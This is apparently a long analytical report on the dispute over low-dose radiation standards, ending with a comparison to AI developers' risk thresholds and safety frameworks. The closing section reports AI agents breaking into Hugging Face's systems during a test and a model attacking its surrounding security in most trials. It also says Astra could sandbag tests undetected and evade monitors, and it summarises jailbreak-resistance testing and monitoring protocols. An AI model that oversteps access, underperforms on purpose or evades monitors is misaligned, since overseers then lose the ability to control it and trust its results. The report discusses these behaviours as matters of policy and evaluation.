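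INWORKS, the later international study, supports Mancuso's view that work at nuclear plants can raise the risk of cancer. But it found an increase of only half a percent per rem, so doubling the rate of solid cancers would take roughly 200 rem. Irwin Bross, a biostatistician in Buffalo who considered the Hanford paper one of the two main studies of its kind, put the doubling dose near 5 rads. The comparison is rough because Bross was mostly concerned with leukemia, which is more sensitive to radiation. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain unless the early estimates were much too high.

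### Calabrese and the 1956 panel

Scientists who think the official estimates are too high also say the establishment has suppressed the truth. Calabrese's main accusation is against the genetics panel behind the National Academy's 1956 report, which endorsed the linear no-threshold model for inherited damage. He writes that when the panel's members estimated how many mutations a dose of 10 rem would cause, one of them, the Nobel laureate George Beadle, gave a range from 100,000 to 200 million. He says the panel deliberately hid such disagreements because it feared nobody would take its recommendations seriously.

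Jerry Cuttler, an ally of Calabrese, asked the journal *Science* to retract the paper it had published from the panel's work. He complained that the Academy had not answered Calabrese's repeated letters about how to pursue a claim of misconduct by a committee. Marcia McNutt, the editor, replied in August 2015 that the journal had considered his concerns carefully, according to correspondence reproduced on the blog Atomic Insights. *Science* has not retracted the paper.

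The panel behaved badly if it hid a two-thousandfold range from the public. But Calabrese himself says the members differed this widely even when they had to base their estimates on the linear model. They disagreed about how much genetic harm a dose does, so publishing the range would not have given anybody evidence of a safe dose. The panel did not estimate cancer risks, and Calabrese notes that its successor declined in 1960 to support the linear model for cancer, so it is hard to argue that the Academy had closed the question.

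The case for the model today also depends much less on the 1956 panel than his history suggests. In *The scientific jigsaw puzzle*, Beyea points to three studies of people exposed over long periods, which suggest that slow exposure is no safer than a single dose and may be worse. This evidence does not rebut the charge of concealment, but it means the charge would not settle what regulators should believe now, even if it were true.

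Critics of the model have also had places to publish. Calabrese has presented his case in scientific journals, and the American Nuclear Society published other skeptics in the papers for a special session on low-level radiation. These critics have been able to make their case, but they have mostly failed to persuade American standard-setting committees.

Bross made nearly the same accusation against official panels, but he thought they *underestimated* the risk. In *A 1980 Reassessment of the Health Hazards of Low-Level Ionizing Radiation*, Bross (1980) said that the panels had conflicts of interest and used a "divide and conquer" strategy of dismissing alarming studies one at a time. He had more than twenty such studies, and he argued that even if each had a fifty-fifty chance of being a false alarm, the chance that all of them were false alarms was far below one in a thousand.

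Bross was right that several weak studies can be convincing together. But his odds are valid only if the studies shared no errors and nobody chose them because they were positive. If researchers make four hundred comparisons and radiation has no effect, about twenty will appear to show one at a 5% false-positive rate. Bross counted mainly the studies that found harm, and he complained that an official list left out news media reports. A panel could reject his conclusion for good scientific reasons even if its members had conflicts of interest.

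### Funding, publication and data

Cutting a scientist's funding is easy to defend, because contracts end and most projects have weaknesses. But it is a poor way to silence that scientist, since Mancuso published his most controversial paper in the year he lost his contract and Tamplin went on criticizing the Commission. A cut can still keep other people quiet, especially when managers suggest, as Morgan and Gofman both recalled, that colleagues will lose their jobs too.

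Changing or delaying a paper works faster, but colleagues often see it happen. W. S. Snyder, Morgan's assistant director, called the treatment of Morgan's talk censorship, and other colleagues were disgusted. A manager can have honest reasons for requesting changes to a paper, and Dunning may have had some for criticizing Knapp's, but it is much harder to present destroying 250 copies while the author is on vacation as review.

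Withholding data does the most lasting harm because it can prevent others from finding out who was right. Morgan later chaired a fund, created by a lawsuit settlement over the Three Mile Island accident, that gave Stewart about $2 million to continue her studies of nuclear workers. He said it took ten years to get the raw data from the government and that the Freedom of Information Act "would not work". He recalled that the government released the data only after a former Los Alamos scientist testified that he had found more cancers in the Denver area and could not publish the result. Morgan also recalled constant pressure at Oak Ridge to shred the records of film badges, which measured each worker's dose.

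These are one man's recollections, but the length of Stewart's wait is difficult to justify. Although the government had a duty to protect workers' medical privacy, the Mount Sinai researchers reanalyzed the Hanford data in less than five months, so outsiders could evidently study the workers without harming them.

### Retaliation or a judgment of quality

Managers sometimes have to end a bad study, and the scientist in charge will often think the decision unfair. To judge whether it was a punishment, it helps to know when managers first complained about the scientist and how they treated comparable people. Walker relied on both kinds of evidence when he concluded that Livermore had punished Tamplin. Neither helps Mancuso's case much, because his funders had wanted to replace him years before the dispute over Milham, and nothing is known about how they treated other scientists with similar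 contracts.

Officials may also reveal their motives by demanding less proof for findings they like, as Totter did with the two halves of Tamplin's fallout paper. Mancuso's complaint is less clear evidence of this. If officials pressed him in 1974 to release results he considered premature, they may have wanted propaganda against Milham, or they may, as they said, have wanted some published results from a study that had run for ten years.

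Private memoranda can also help, because people are often more candid in them. Dunning's remarks about the press show that he had another reason to oppose the paper, though they do not prove that his technical criticisms were insincere. There is little comparable evidence in Morgan's case, so it makes sense to treat his story as no more than plausible.

Whether a scientist was treated fairly is a separate question from whether the scientist was right. Knapp's estimates held up, and he kept a career in government research. Mancuso may have deserved better from the Energy Department, but his paper left out the survivors. Anyone can check that omission without trusting the department, though few people outside the field were likely to. Gilbert published her criticisms with the department's money, from a laboratory that worked for it, so Mancuso's supporters had an easy reason to dismiss even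 the good ones.

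## How departures produced rival camps and lasting distrust

By early 1974 Gofman, Tamplin and Morgan had all left the Commission's laboratories. Gofman was back at Berkeley and Morgan was teaching in Georgia. Tamplin worked in Washington for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group whose lawyers often challenged the Commission. The Commission no longer had to answer for what the three men said, but it also had less influence over them.

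In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), published the year Tamplin lost his staff, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways that people unhappy with an organization can respond. They can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice because the members who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave.

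Hirschman got the idea in Nigeria, where the state railway served its customers badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. The customers who minded most switched to trucks and stopped complaining, and the government covered the railway's losses. The managers therefore felt little pressure to improve from either complaints or lost revenue.

The possibility of leaving can have the opposite effect, because managers listen more carefully to people who might go, as long as losing them would hurt. Loyalty also helps, since it makes people argue for longer before they give up on an organization. Hirschman also recognized that some exits are incomplete. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, so the choice is between speaking from inside the government and speaking from outside it.

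### What the departures cost the Commission

Gofman's case partly supports Hirschman's claim about threats. Because he could return to a professorship whenever he liked, he spoke more freely than the two colleagues who visited him at night to agree in private. His freedom to leave also gave him some protection, since the Commission's staff saw drawbacks to dismissing him. But it gave him little influence over the dose limits, because Congress paid for the laboratories whether or not he worked there, much as the Nigerian government paid for the railway.

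It is harder to show that the departures weakened dissent among those who stayed. By Walker's figures, the Commission and its contractors employed about 132,000 people in 1969, so losing a few scientists could not have changed what the average employee thought. Hirschman's argument, though, is about the few who speak up. If Gofman's two visitors were typical, other people at Livermore shared his opinion, and the laboratory lost somebody willing to express it.

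The regulatory staff are a partial counterexample. They stayed, kept arguing, and got their 5-millirem design objectives in 1971. But pressure from outside critics, including Gofman and Tamplin, probably made the staff's proposal easier to adopt. Hirschman's theory allows for this, since people who leave can keep speaking, but it means an exit can sometimes strengthen those who stay.

### The dissenters as outsiders

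In 1971 Gofman helped start the Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, which campaigned against nuclear power. He chaired it for decades, and it published several of his later books on radiation and cancer. He no longer needed a funder's approval or a laboratory's typists, but specialists could ignore him more easily because he also no longer had to satisfy peer reviewers.

Tamplin took a more formal route through the Natural Resources Defense Council. In February 1974 the group petitioned the Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for much tighter limits on "hot particles", tiny, highly radioactive specks that can lodge deep in the lung. Tamplin and Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Council, set out the scientific case in *Radiation Standards for Hot Particles* (Tamplin and Cochran, 1974).

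Their argument began with the alpha particles that plutonium-239 emits, which carry a lot of energy but travel only about 0.045 millimeters in soft tissue. A speck of plutonium therefore gives an enormous dose to the cells beside it and none to the rest of the lung. Regulators calculated the dose as if the energy were spread evenly over the whole lung.

Radiation specialists already corrected for uneven doses with the distribution factor, which is the number of cancers an uneven dose causes divided by the number the same dose would cause if spread evenly. The factor was 5 for plutonium in bone. Nobody had assigned one for specks in the lung, so it was 1 in practice, and Tamplin and Cochran wanted to raise it to 115,000.

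The guidelines allowed a worker's lungs to hold 0.016 microcuries of plutonium. (A curie measures how fast radioactive material decays.) Tamplin and Cochran thought a speck became dangerous at about 0.07 millionths of a microcurie, so the allowed amount could consist of roughly 230,000 dangerous specks. They estimated that each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing cancer and proposed a limit of two per worker, which meant the guidelines allowed about 115,000 times too many. They relied heavily on tumors in irradiated rat skin and on a theory Donald Geesaman had developed at Livermore.

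If they were right, a worker carrying the permitted amount as hot particles could expect about 115 lung cancers, so cancer was practically certain. This made the theory much easier to test than most claims about low doses. About 25 men had inhaled plutonium at Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project, and none of them had developed lung cancer by the time of the petition. A group that small could never show a slight increase in risk, but it could provide evidence against a theory that predicted so many cancers. The evidence was not conclusive, because some of the plutonium the men inhaled may not have been in particles of the dangerous size.

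In the report, Tamplin and Cochran noted that 3 micrograms of plutonium in the lungs had caused cancer in dogs, and that 200 million kilograms might eventually pass through the nuclear industry. By their reasoning, that is tens of quadrillions of cancer doses. This figure is a poor guide to how many people would fall ill, because nearly all of that plutonium would never reach anyone's lungs. Gofman and Tamplin's estimate for 170 millirem had a similar weakness, since it assumed a dose that people were not receiving.

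In 1976 a National Academy of Sciences committee found no good evidence that hot particles were more dangerous than the same amount of plutonium spread evenly through the lung. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had inherited the petition, denied it that year. Tamplin lost on the science, but he got a better hearing than he had in 1970, because officials had to answer a specific claim in writing regardless of his manners or his standing at Livermore.

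Some later dissenters moved from one camp to the other. In 1976 Robert Pollard, an NRC engineer, resigned over reactor safety and joined the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group and one of the industry's most persistent critics. He brought the group his expertise and his knowledge of the agency's files, but he could no longer object at the agency's meetings as an employee.

### What the two camps believed

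In *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) measured how far apart the camps had grown. They surveyed scientists and engineers at four Energy Department laboratories (Sandia, Los Alamos, Lawrence Berkeley and Pacific Northwest) and a random sample of the 80,000 members of the UCS Action Network. Just over half of each group replied. The analysis covers the 872 laboratory staff and 865 UCS members who had a master's degree or doctorate.

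The questionnaire described three dose-response models: the linear no-threshold model, a threshold model, and a "supralinear" model, in which each rem does more harm at low doses than at high ones. The researchers asked which model was most likely to be correct, and then which one regulators should assume when setting public safety standards.

| Model | Laboratories: most likely correct | UCS: most likely correct | Laboratories: for standards | UCS: for standards |
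|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70% | 48% | 28% | 16% |
| Linear no-threshold | 12% | 21% | 43% | 36% |
| Supralinear | 3% | 10% | 17% | 36% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 12% | 12% |

The threshold model was the most common belief in both groups, even though the UCS is known for warning about radiation. Among people who gave a definite answer, 53 percent of the laboratory staff and 50 percent of the UCS members chose a more cautious model for setting standards than the one they believed, while less than 1 percent of either group chose a less cautious one. The two groups were therefore about equally willing to add a margin of safety, and disagreed more about how harmful low doses were.

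The survey probably overstates belief in a true threshold, because its threshold option was worded as a "quadratic relationship" with minimal effects at low doses, which combines two models. Someone who believed that low doses do small but real harm may well have chosen the same answer as someone who believed in a safe dose.

Few respondents were likely to be experts on radiation and cancer. Almost half of the laboratory group were engineers, and only 4 percent worked in the life sciences, compared with 29 percent of the UCS group. The survey is better evidence of what technically trained people in the two camps thought than of what radiation biologists thought.

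Barke and colleagues then examined whether people's values explained who moved to a more cautious model. Among those who believed in a threshold, people were more likely to want standards based on the supralinear model if they held egalitarian views or objected to imposing risks on others, and less likely if they thought experts should make technical decisions. Each extra point on a seven-point egalitarianism scale raised the odds of this shift by about 35 percent, and the average UCS member scored a point and a half higher than the average laboratory employee. Whether people called themselves liberal or conservative made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for their other views.

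Together, these values, age, sex and field of work accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in how far people shifted. *Reconciling Scientists' Beliefs about Radiation Risks and Social Norms* (Silva, Jenkins-Smith and Barke, 2007), the published version of the study, calls this "a modest percentage". Values clearly had some effect, but they were still a poor predictor of which model a scientist wanted regulators to use. Knowing which of the two groups a scientist belonged to did not detectably improve the prediction.

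### Did the camps split, or were they different from the start?

A single survey cannot show whether people changed their minds after joining a group or joined because they already agreed with it. Barke and colleagues expected both, along with pressure from the organizations. Other evidence suggests that most of the difference came from who joined.

The UCS started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, after student activists challenged faculty members to take part in disputes over technology. It did not begin as a refuge for people who had left the Commission, and Gofman and Tamplin still had their jobs while it was forming. Only a few scientists are known to have left the nuclear program over radiation doses, far too few to account for a network of 80,000 people.

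The groups also differed on matters that have little to do with radiation. On a scale from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative), the laboratory staff averaged 4.4 and the UCS members 2.5. An argument over dose limits is unlikely to have caused a gap that large. People with different politics probably chose different employers and joined different organizations. The laboratory respondents averaged 44 years old, so few of them can have been working there when Tamplin left.

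Hirschman's mechanism therefore helps explain why the Commission lost some of its boldest internal critics and why the opposing side had former insiders to speak for it, but not why thousands of other scientists were on that side. The quarrel of 1969 may still have influenced later choices, because a young scientist who had read about Tamplin's eleven staff could easily decide to work somewhere else, though no survey could count the people who never applied.

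### Why the distrust lasted

Walker describes the Commission as a target of sharp criticism from both sides of the nuclear debate. Congress voted to abolish it in 1974, not long after the dissenters left. In January 1975 its regulators became the NRC, and its research and weapons programs went to a new energy agency that later became part of the Energy Department. This separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The critics were partly responsible, but the 1973 oil embargo had also made politicians want a single agency for energy research.

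The new arrangement left parts of the dispute unsettled. The NRC inherited the old agency's regulatory staff and rules, including the 500-millirem limit. Research on the health of nuclear workers went to the part of government that built reactors and weapons. When that part of government ended Mancuso's contract, his supporters could accuse it of the same conflict of interest that critics had alleged at the old agency.

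The 1971 objectives had not won much trust either, although they were a hundred times stricter than the individual limit. The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a possible explanation in 1993, when he argued that people lose trust more easily than they gain it.

Slovic and his colleagues asked 103 college students to imagine living near a nuclear power plant and to rate how much each of 45 possible news events would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. The only favorable event that raised trust a lot was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down.

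Slovic thought bad events are easier to notice because an accident or a lie happens on a particular day, while years of safe operation produce no news. People also tend to find sources of bad news more believable. Distrust can also perpetuate itself, since somebody who distrusts an agency will avoid dealing with it and read its actions in the worst light.

The study is fairly weak evidence about real controversies. The students judged imaginary events, and nobody followed their trust over time. The good and bad events also differed in importance, and it is hard to say how much good news would match a serious accident. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested the idea on 396 people in Britain, using genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect overall, but people with firm opinions mostly interpreted events to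 fit their existing beliefs. Bad news clearly outweighed good news only among people whose views were in the middle.

The reactions of 1971 fit Poortinga and Pidgeon's result at least as well as Slovic's. Karl Morgan, who still thought well of the Commission's standards, defended the new objectives, while Gofman, who had concluded that its officials were dishonest, dismissed the objectives. If people with firm views read the same event in opposite ways, a concession will do little to reconcile camps that have already formed. It may still persuade people who have not picked a side, which is a reason to make it early.

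Money also prolonged the dispute. Barke and colleagues cite federal auditors' estimate that the cost of a planned nuclear waste repository in Nevada would rise from $35 billion to over $1 trillion as the permitted dose fell from 100 millirem a year to less than 10. With so much at stake, each side had reason to watch who advised the government. In 1997, Congress asked the academy for a new assessment of low doses, and critics of the nuclear industry complained that the nominees to the BEIR VII committee favored looser standards. The academy made a few changes to the membership. The committee's 2005 report supported the linear model, which a panel friendly to industry would have been unlikely to do.

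The people who wrote the standards faced suspicion as well. The Health Physics Society, whose members specialize in radiation protection, said in 2001 that the linear model overestimates risk. Some advocates of stricter limits called the society "a labor union for the nuclear industry". The remark was unfair to many members, but it shows why a technical statement from the society could settle little, because anyone who thought its members were protecting their jobs would discount it.

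### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

The latest attempt to change the American rules came from the opposite direction. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold model and on the principle that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable". *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the order's claim that both "lack sound scientific basis". Trump also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, which would let a regulator accept any dose below a fixed number without asking for further reductions. He wanted to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

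About two months later, the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory published a report in favor of dropping the "reasonably achievable" principle and raising the dose limits for workers and the public. The department removed the principle from its own rules in January 2026 and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, adopted no direct replacement. Zhang reports that the department made the change without a public rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and has to consider comments.

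The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did hold a public rulemaking, and it rejected the order's main scientific suggestion. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, its July 2026 proposal, concluded that no alternative to the linear model was ready for use in regulation and that the evidence did not support determinate limits for cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis that put any possible threshold at no more than 1 rem, a fifth of what a worker may receive in a year.

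The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed removing the "reasonably achievable" principle. It argued that the principle had come to mean reducing doses "without a reasonable stopping point", even where a reduction was expensive and did almost no good. This complaint has some merit. But when the commission turned down three petitions to abandon the linear model in 2021, it explained that the principle required only reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose. It now says this description is still true and that the trouble lies in how people have applied the principle. That may be so, but the change of policy followed a presidential order, and a skeptic will doubt that experience alone prompted it.

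The standard dose limits would stay, but with more exceptions. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) explains that a worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the five-year average stayed below it. (ALARA stands for "as low as reasonably achievable".) Facilities could also apply for higher public dose limits in particular cases. The level at which radioactive releases trigger a review would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year.

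The NRC estimates that the higher level for releases, a change Trump asked for, would increase a person's risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 percent to 0.09 percent. The agency's figures come from the linear model, which Trump attacked. Someone who received 25 millirem every year for 70 years would accumulate 1.75 rem, and at 500 deaths per million person-rem the risk is about 0.09 percent.

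#### Where the professions stand

The American Nuclear Society, which represents people who work in nuclear science and engineering, agrees that operators often reduce doses just to reduce them. According to Zhang, it accepts the principle itself as a way to weigh the cost of a reduction against its benefit. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements concluded in 2018 that the science had not changed enough to justify new numerical limits, except possibly for the lens of the eye, where the evidence pointed toward a stricter limit.

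The Health Physics Society is divided. *A Gold Standard of Science* (Rentetzi, 2025) describes how Calabrese's attack on the linear model gained support among American health physicists. Beyea, who writes and reviews papers for the society's journal, objected that two former presidents of the society had embraced Calabrese's theories of scientific misconduct without acknowledging the published criticisms. This dispute is between people who share a profession and read the same journal, whereas the older one was between insiders and outsiders.

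Two health physicists interviewed by Nuclear News do not fit neatly into either camp. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University thought the proposal broadly matched current science but left out important studies that support the linear model. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University favored the new graded approach, in which precautions increase with the dose, but she worried that employers might reward workers for accepting higher exposures. She also did not see how the agency could relax the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose.

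#### Dissent and departures

Some disagreement became public before the proposal did. In March, *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (Camacho, 2026) reported that a draft circulating inside the NRC would loosen some dose limits. It cited three people familiar with the draft, who may or may not have worked there. The July version kept the standard limits. The publicity might have led to the change, or officials might have revised the draft for other reasons, since they postponed publication several times.

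Two of the NRC's five commissioners left in the summer of 2025. Trump fired Christopher Hanson in June, and Annie Caputo resigned the next month. Hanson said the president had given no cause, and Caputo said she wanted to spend more time with her family, so neither departure was clearly about dose limits. Still, Hanson's firing gave employees reason to be careful about what they said.

Former officials have been freer to object. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) draws on a group of more than 800 former EPA employees and appointees. It calls the changes "deeply flawed" and asks the NRC to redo or abandon them. Hirschman worried that organizations would lose experience like theirs. These former officials are still using it, but while the NRC must read their comments, it does not have to include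 them in its meetings.

Eleven state attorneys general also filed comments (State Attorneys General, *Comments of the Attorneys General*, 2026). One was from Minnesota, which had fought the Commission over the Monticello plant in 1969. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that more than 550 people joined the NRC's public meeting on the proposal, and that NRC staff ran out of time to answer all their questions.

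#### The same proposal, read two ways

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defended the plan in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, writing that the agency was "not lowering the standard for safety" and that clear rules would help designers of new reactors. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists cited the same plan to argue that the agency was weakening protection even though it had confirmed the linear model.

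The public can at least see where the agency's scientific judgment differs from the president's. The regulatory staff's disagreement with the commissioners stayed private in 1969, but in 2026 the UCS could quote the NRC's conclusion against the president's order. The group still does not trust the proposal, but both camps can now argue from the same statement of the science.

The NRC had not announced a final rule by early December 2026, although McDermott reported that its officials had told reporters in July they expected one within months. The industry wants to go further. In late November the World Nuclear Association, a trade group, complained of a "double standard" because governments regulate tiny doses from nuclear facilities but not from food or airline flights, according to World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026).

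The NRC estimates that its proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Bahadori told Nuclear News that this was "quite small" and that workers might cancel it out by asking for more pay if they thought their jobs had become riskier. He also said that even a small increase in the public's dose would make it harder to rebut claims that nuclear plants are measurably harming their neighbors, a drawback the estimate leaves out. Those claims are easy to rebut now because of the very low release targets, which date from the 1971 objectives.

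## Risk thresholds at AI developers, and the staff who left over them

A regulator can check a nuclear plant's releases against an objective of 5 millirem a year. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have no comparable number. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. Most of these thresholds describe what a model can do. Some employees have resigned because they thought these companies were accepting too much risk, and several of them joined a rival.

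### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three AI abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. The aim is to prevent "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too. Its policy is to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

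Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and ability to commit sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe. The fourth covers AI that automates research, and it is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

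In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Its models could therefore do much of the research without meeting this test, though they would still meet the other one if they could replace everybody.

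Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". They cover similar dangers, and in September 2025 it added one for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The company runs early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching a level.

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, executives accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decides with a Responsible Scaling Officer. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors already impose much of the risk. Google DeepMind uses internal review councils. The Michael Dukakis Institute pointed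 out that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", so outsiders cannot tell how it compares with any other developer's.

### What the companies loosened and tightened

| Date | Developer | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programs, but dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
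| April 2025 | OpenAI | Replaced a ban on releasing models above "medium" risk with a requirement for adequate safeguards; stopped tracking persuasion; gave AI self-improvement its own category | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its general promise to pause, and added public goals and regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
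| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside review of a risk report | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Promised fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all regular staff | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Required monitoring whenever its new Astra model used tools | Tighter |

Anthropic made the largest change. It originally committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead or its competitors all have strong safety measures. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" pausing.

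Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument is that if one careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That could well happen, but Anthropic conceded that this "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had a reason to break it. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others.

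OpenAI has a narrower exception. The company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, with some praising its clearer categories. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version an improvement but "totally inadequate", partly because OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard works. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework applies only to dangers that somebody has already named and can measure.

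### From a test result to a release

OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in the summer of 2026, to Astra. A model meets the threshold for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

OpenAI was already dealing with an accident from earlier that summer, when some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure.

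On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the monitoring system reported a likely serious breach, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

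In further tests, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, but its training data might have included the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also escaped from a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical.

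OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. In a test where people tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. If each attempt had that same chance of success, independent of the others, a person who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards may catch someone who keeps trying, so the true risk could be much lower, but it cannot be calculated from the refusal rate alone.

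The company also tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. Sol tried to do this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. As in the radium studies, seeing no cases does not prove that the risk is zero. A model that misbehaved 3 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all of a hundred tests.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. The company admitted that this would also hold back some people who defend computer systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when testers told it to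 commit sabotage. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules.

OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a release in 27 days. Its policy had been to halt development at this threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it halted some work, continued smaller training runs under stricter controls, and restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on August 28, four days before it declared the model Critical. It had also expected to update the framework before any model got this far, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it began the rewrite after the evidence about Astra had arrived.

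OpenAI can reasonably argue that it specified the safeguards during those weeks, which was all its policy required. It also delayed a valuable product and published facts that made it look worse. But OpenAI wrote the standard, decided when it had met the standard, and stood to profit from the release. The Critical threshold worked much like the Atomic Energy Commission's 1971 design objectives, which an operator could exceed for a time without having to shut down.

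### The four disagreements, applied to AI

The four questions that divided the radiation experts all have a counterpart in AI.

**Size of the risk.** In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. The typical estimate was 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI behave as people intend), thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Nolan (2026) reports both sets of figures in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

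These numbers are informed opinions. Gofman and Tamplin's critics could recalculate the dose to a patient's stomach and show why their own estimate was lower. Nobody can correct an estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction this way, because no experiment or calculation produced it.

A threshold describes what a model could do, just as Gofman and Tamplin's estimate described what the dose limit would allow. The actual harm depends on who can use the model and which safeguards are running. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but the agents were inside its research systems, where it did not monitor every training run that used tools. The company had been more careful about its customers' use of the models than about some of its own use.

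Hubinger thinks the technology Anthropic builds may kill everybody, but he still works there. Anthropic's policy suggests how someone could justify this. If other companies will build dangerous AI regardless, a careful developer near the front may reduce the total risk, even though its own models add to it. Someone with the same estimate of the danger could just as consistently conclude that nobody should build the technology. The two would disagree partly about values and partly about whether competitors would slow down if Anthropic did, and safety tests on Claude cannot settle either point.

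Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. OpenAI proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each step, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It left the exact threshold open. So both companies accept in principle that they should not be the only judges of their own models, but for now they still make the decision.

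### Where the comparison with dose limits fails

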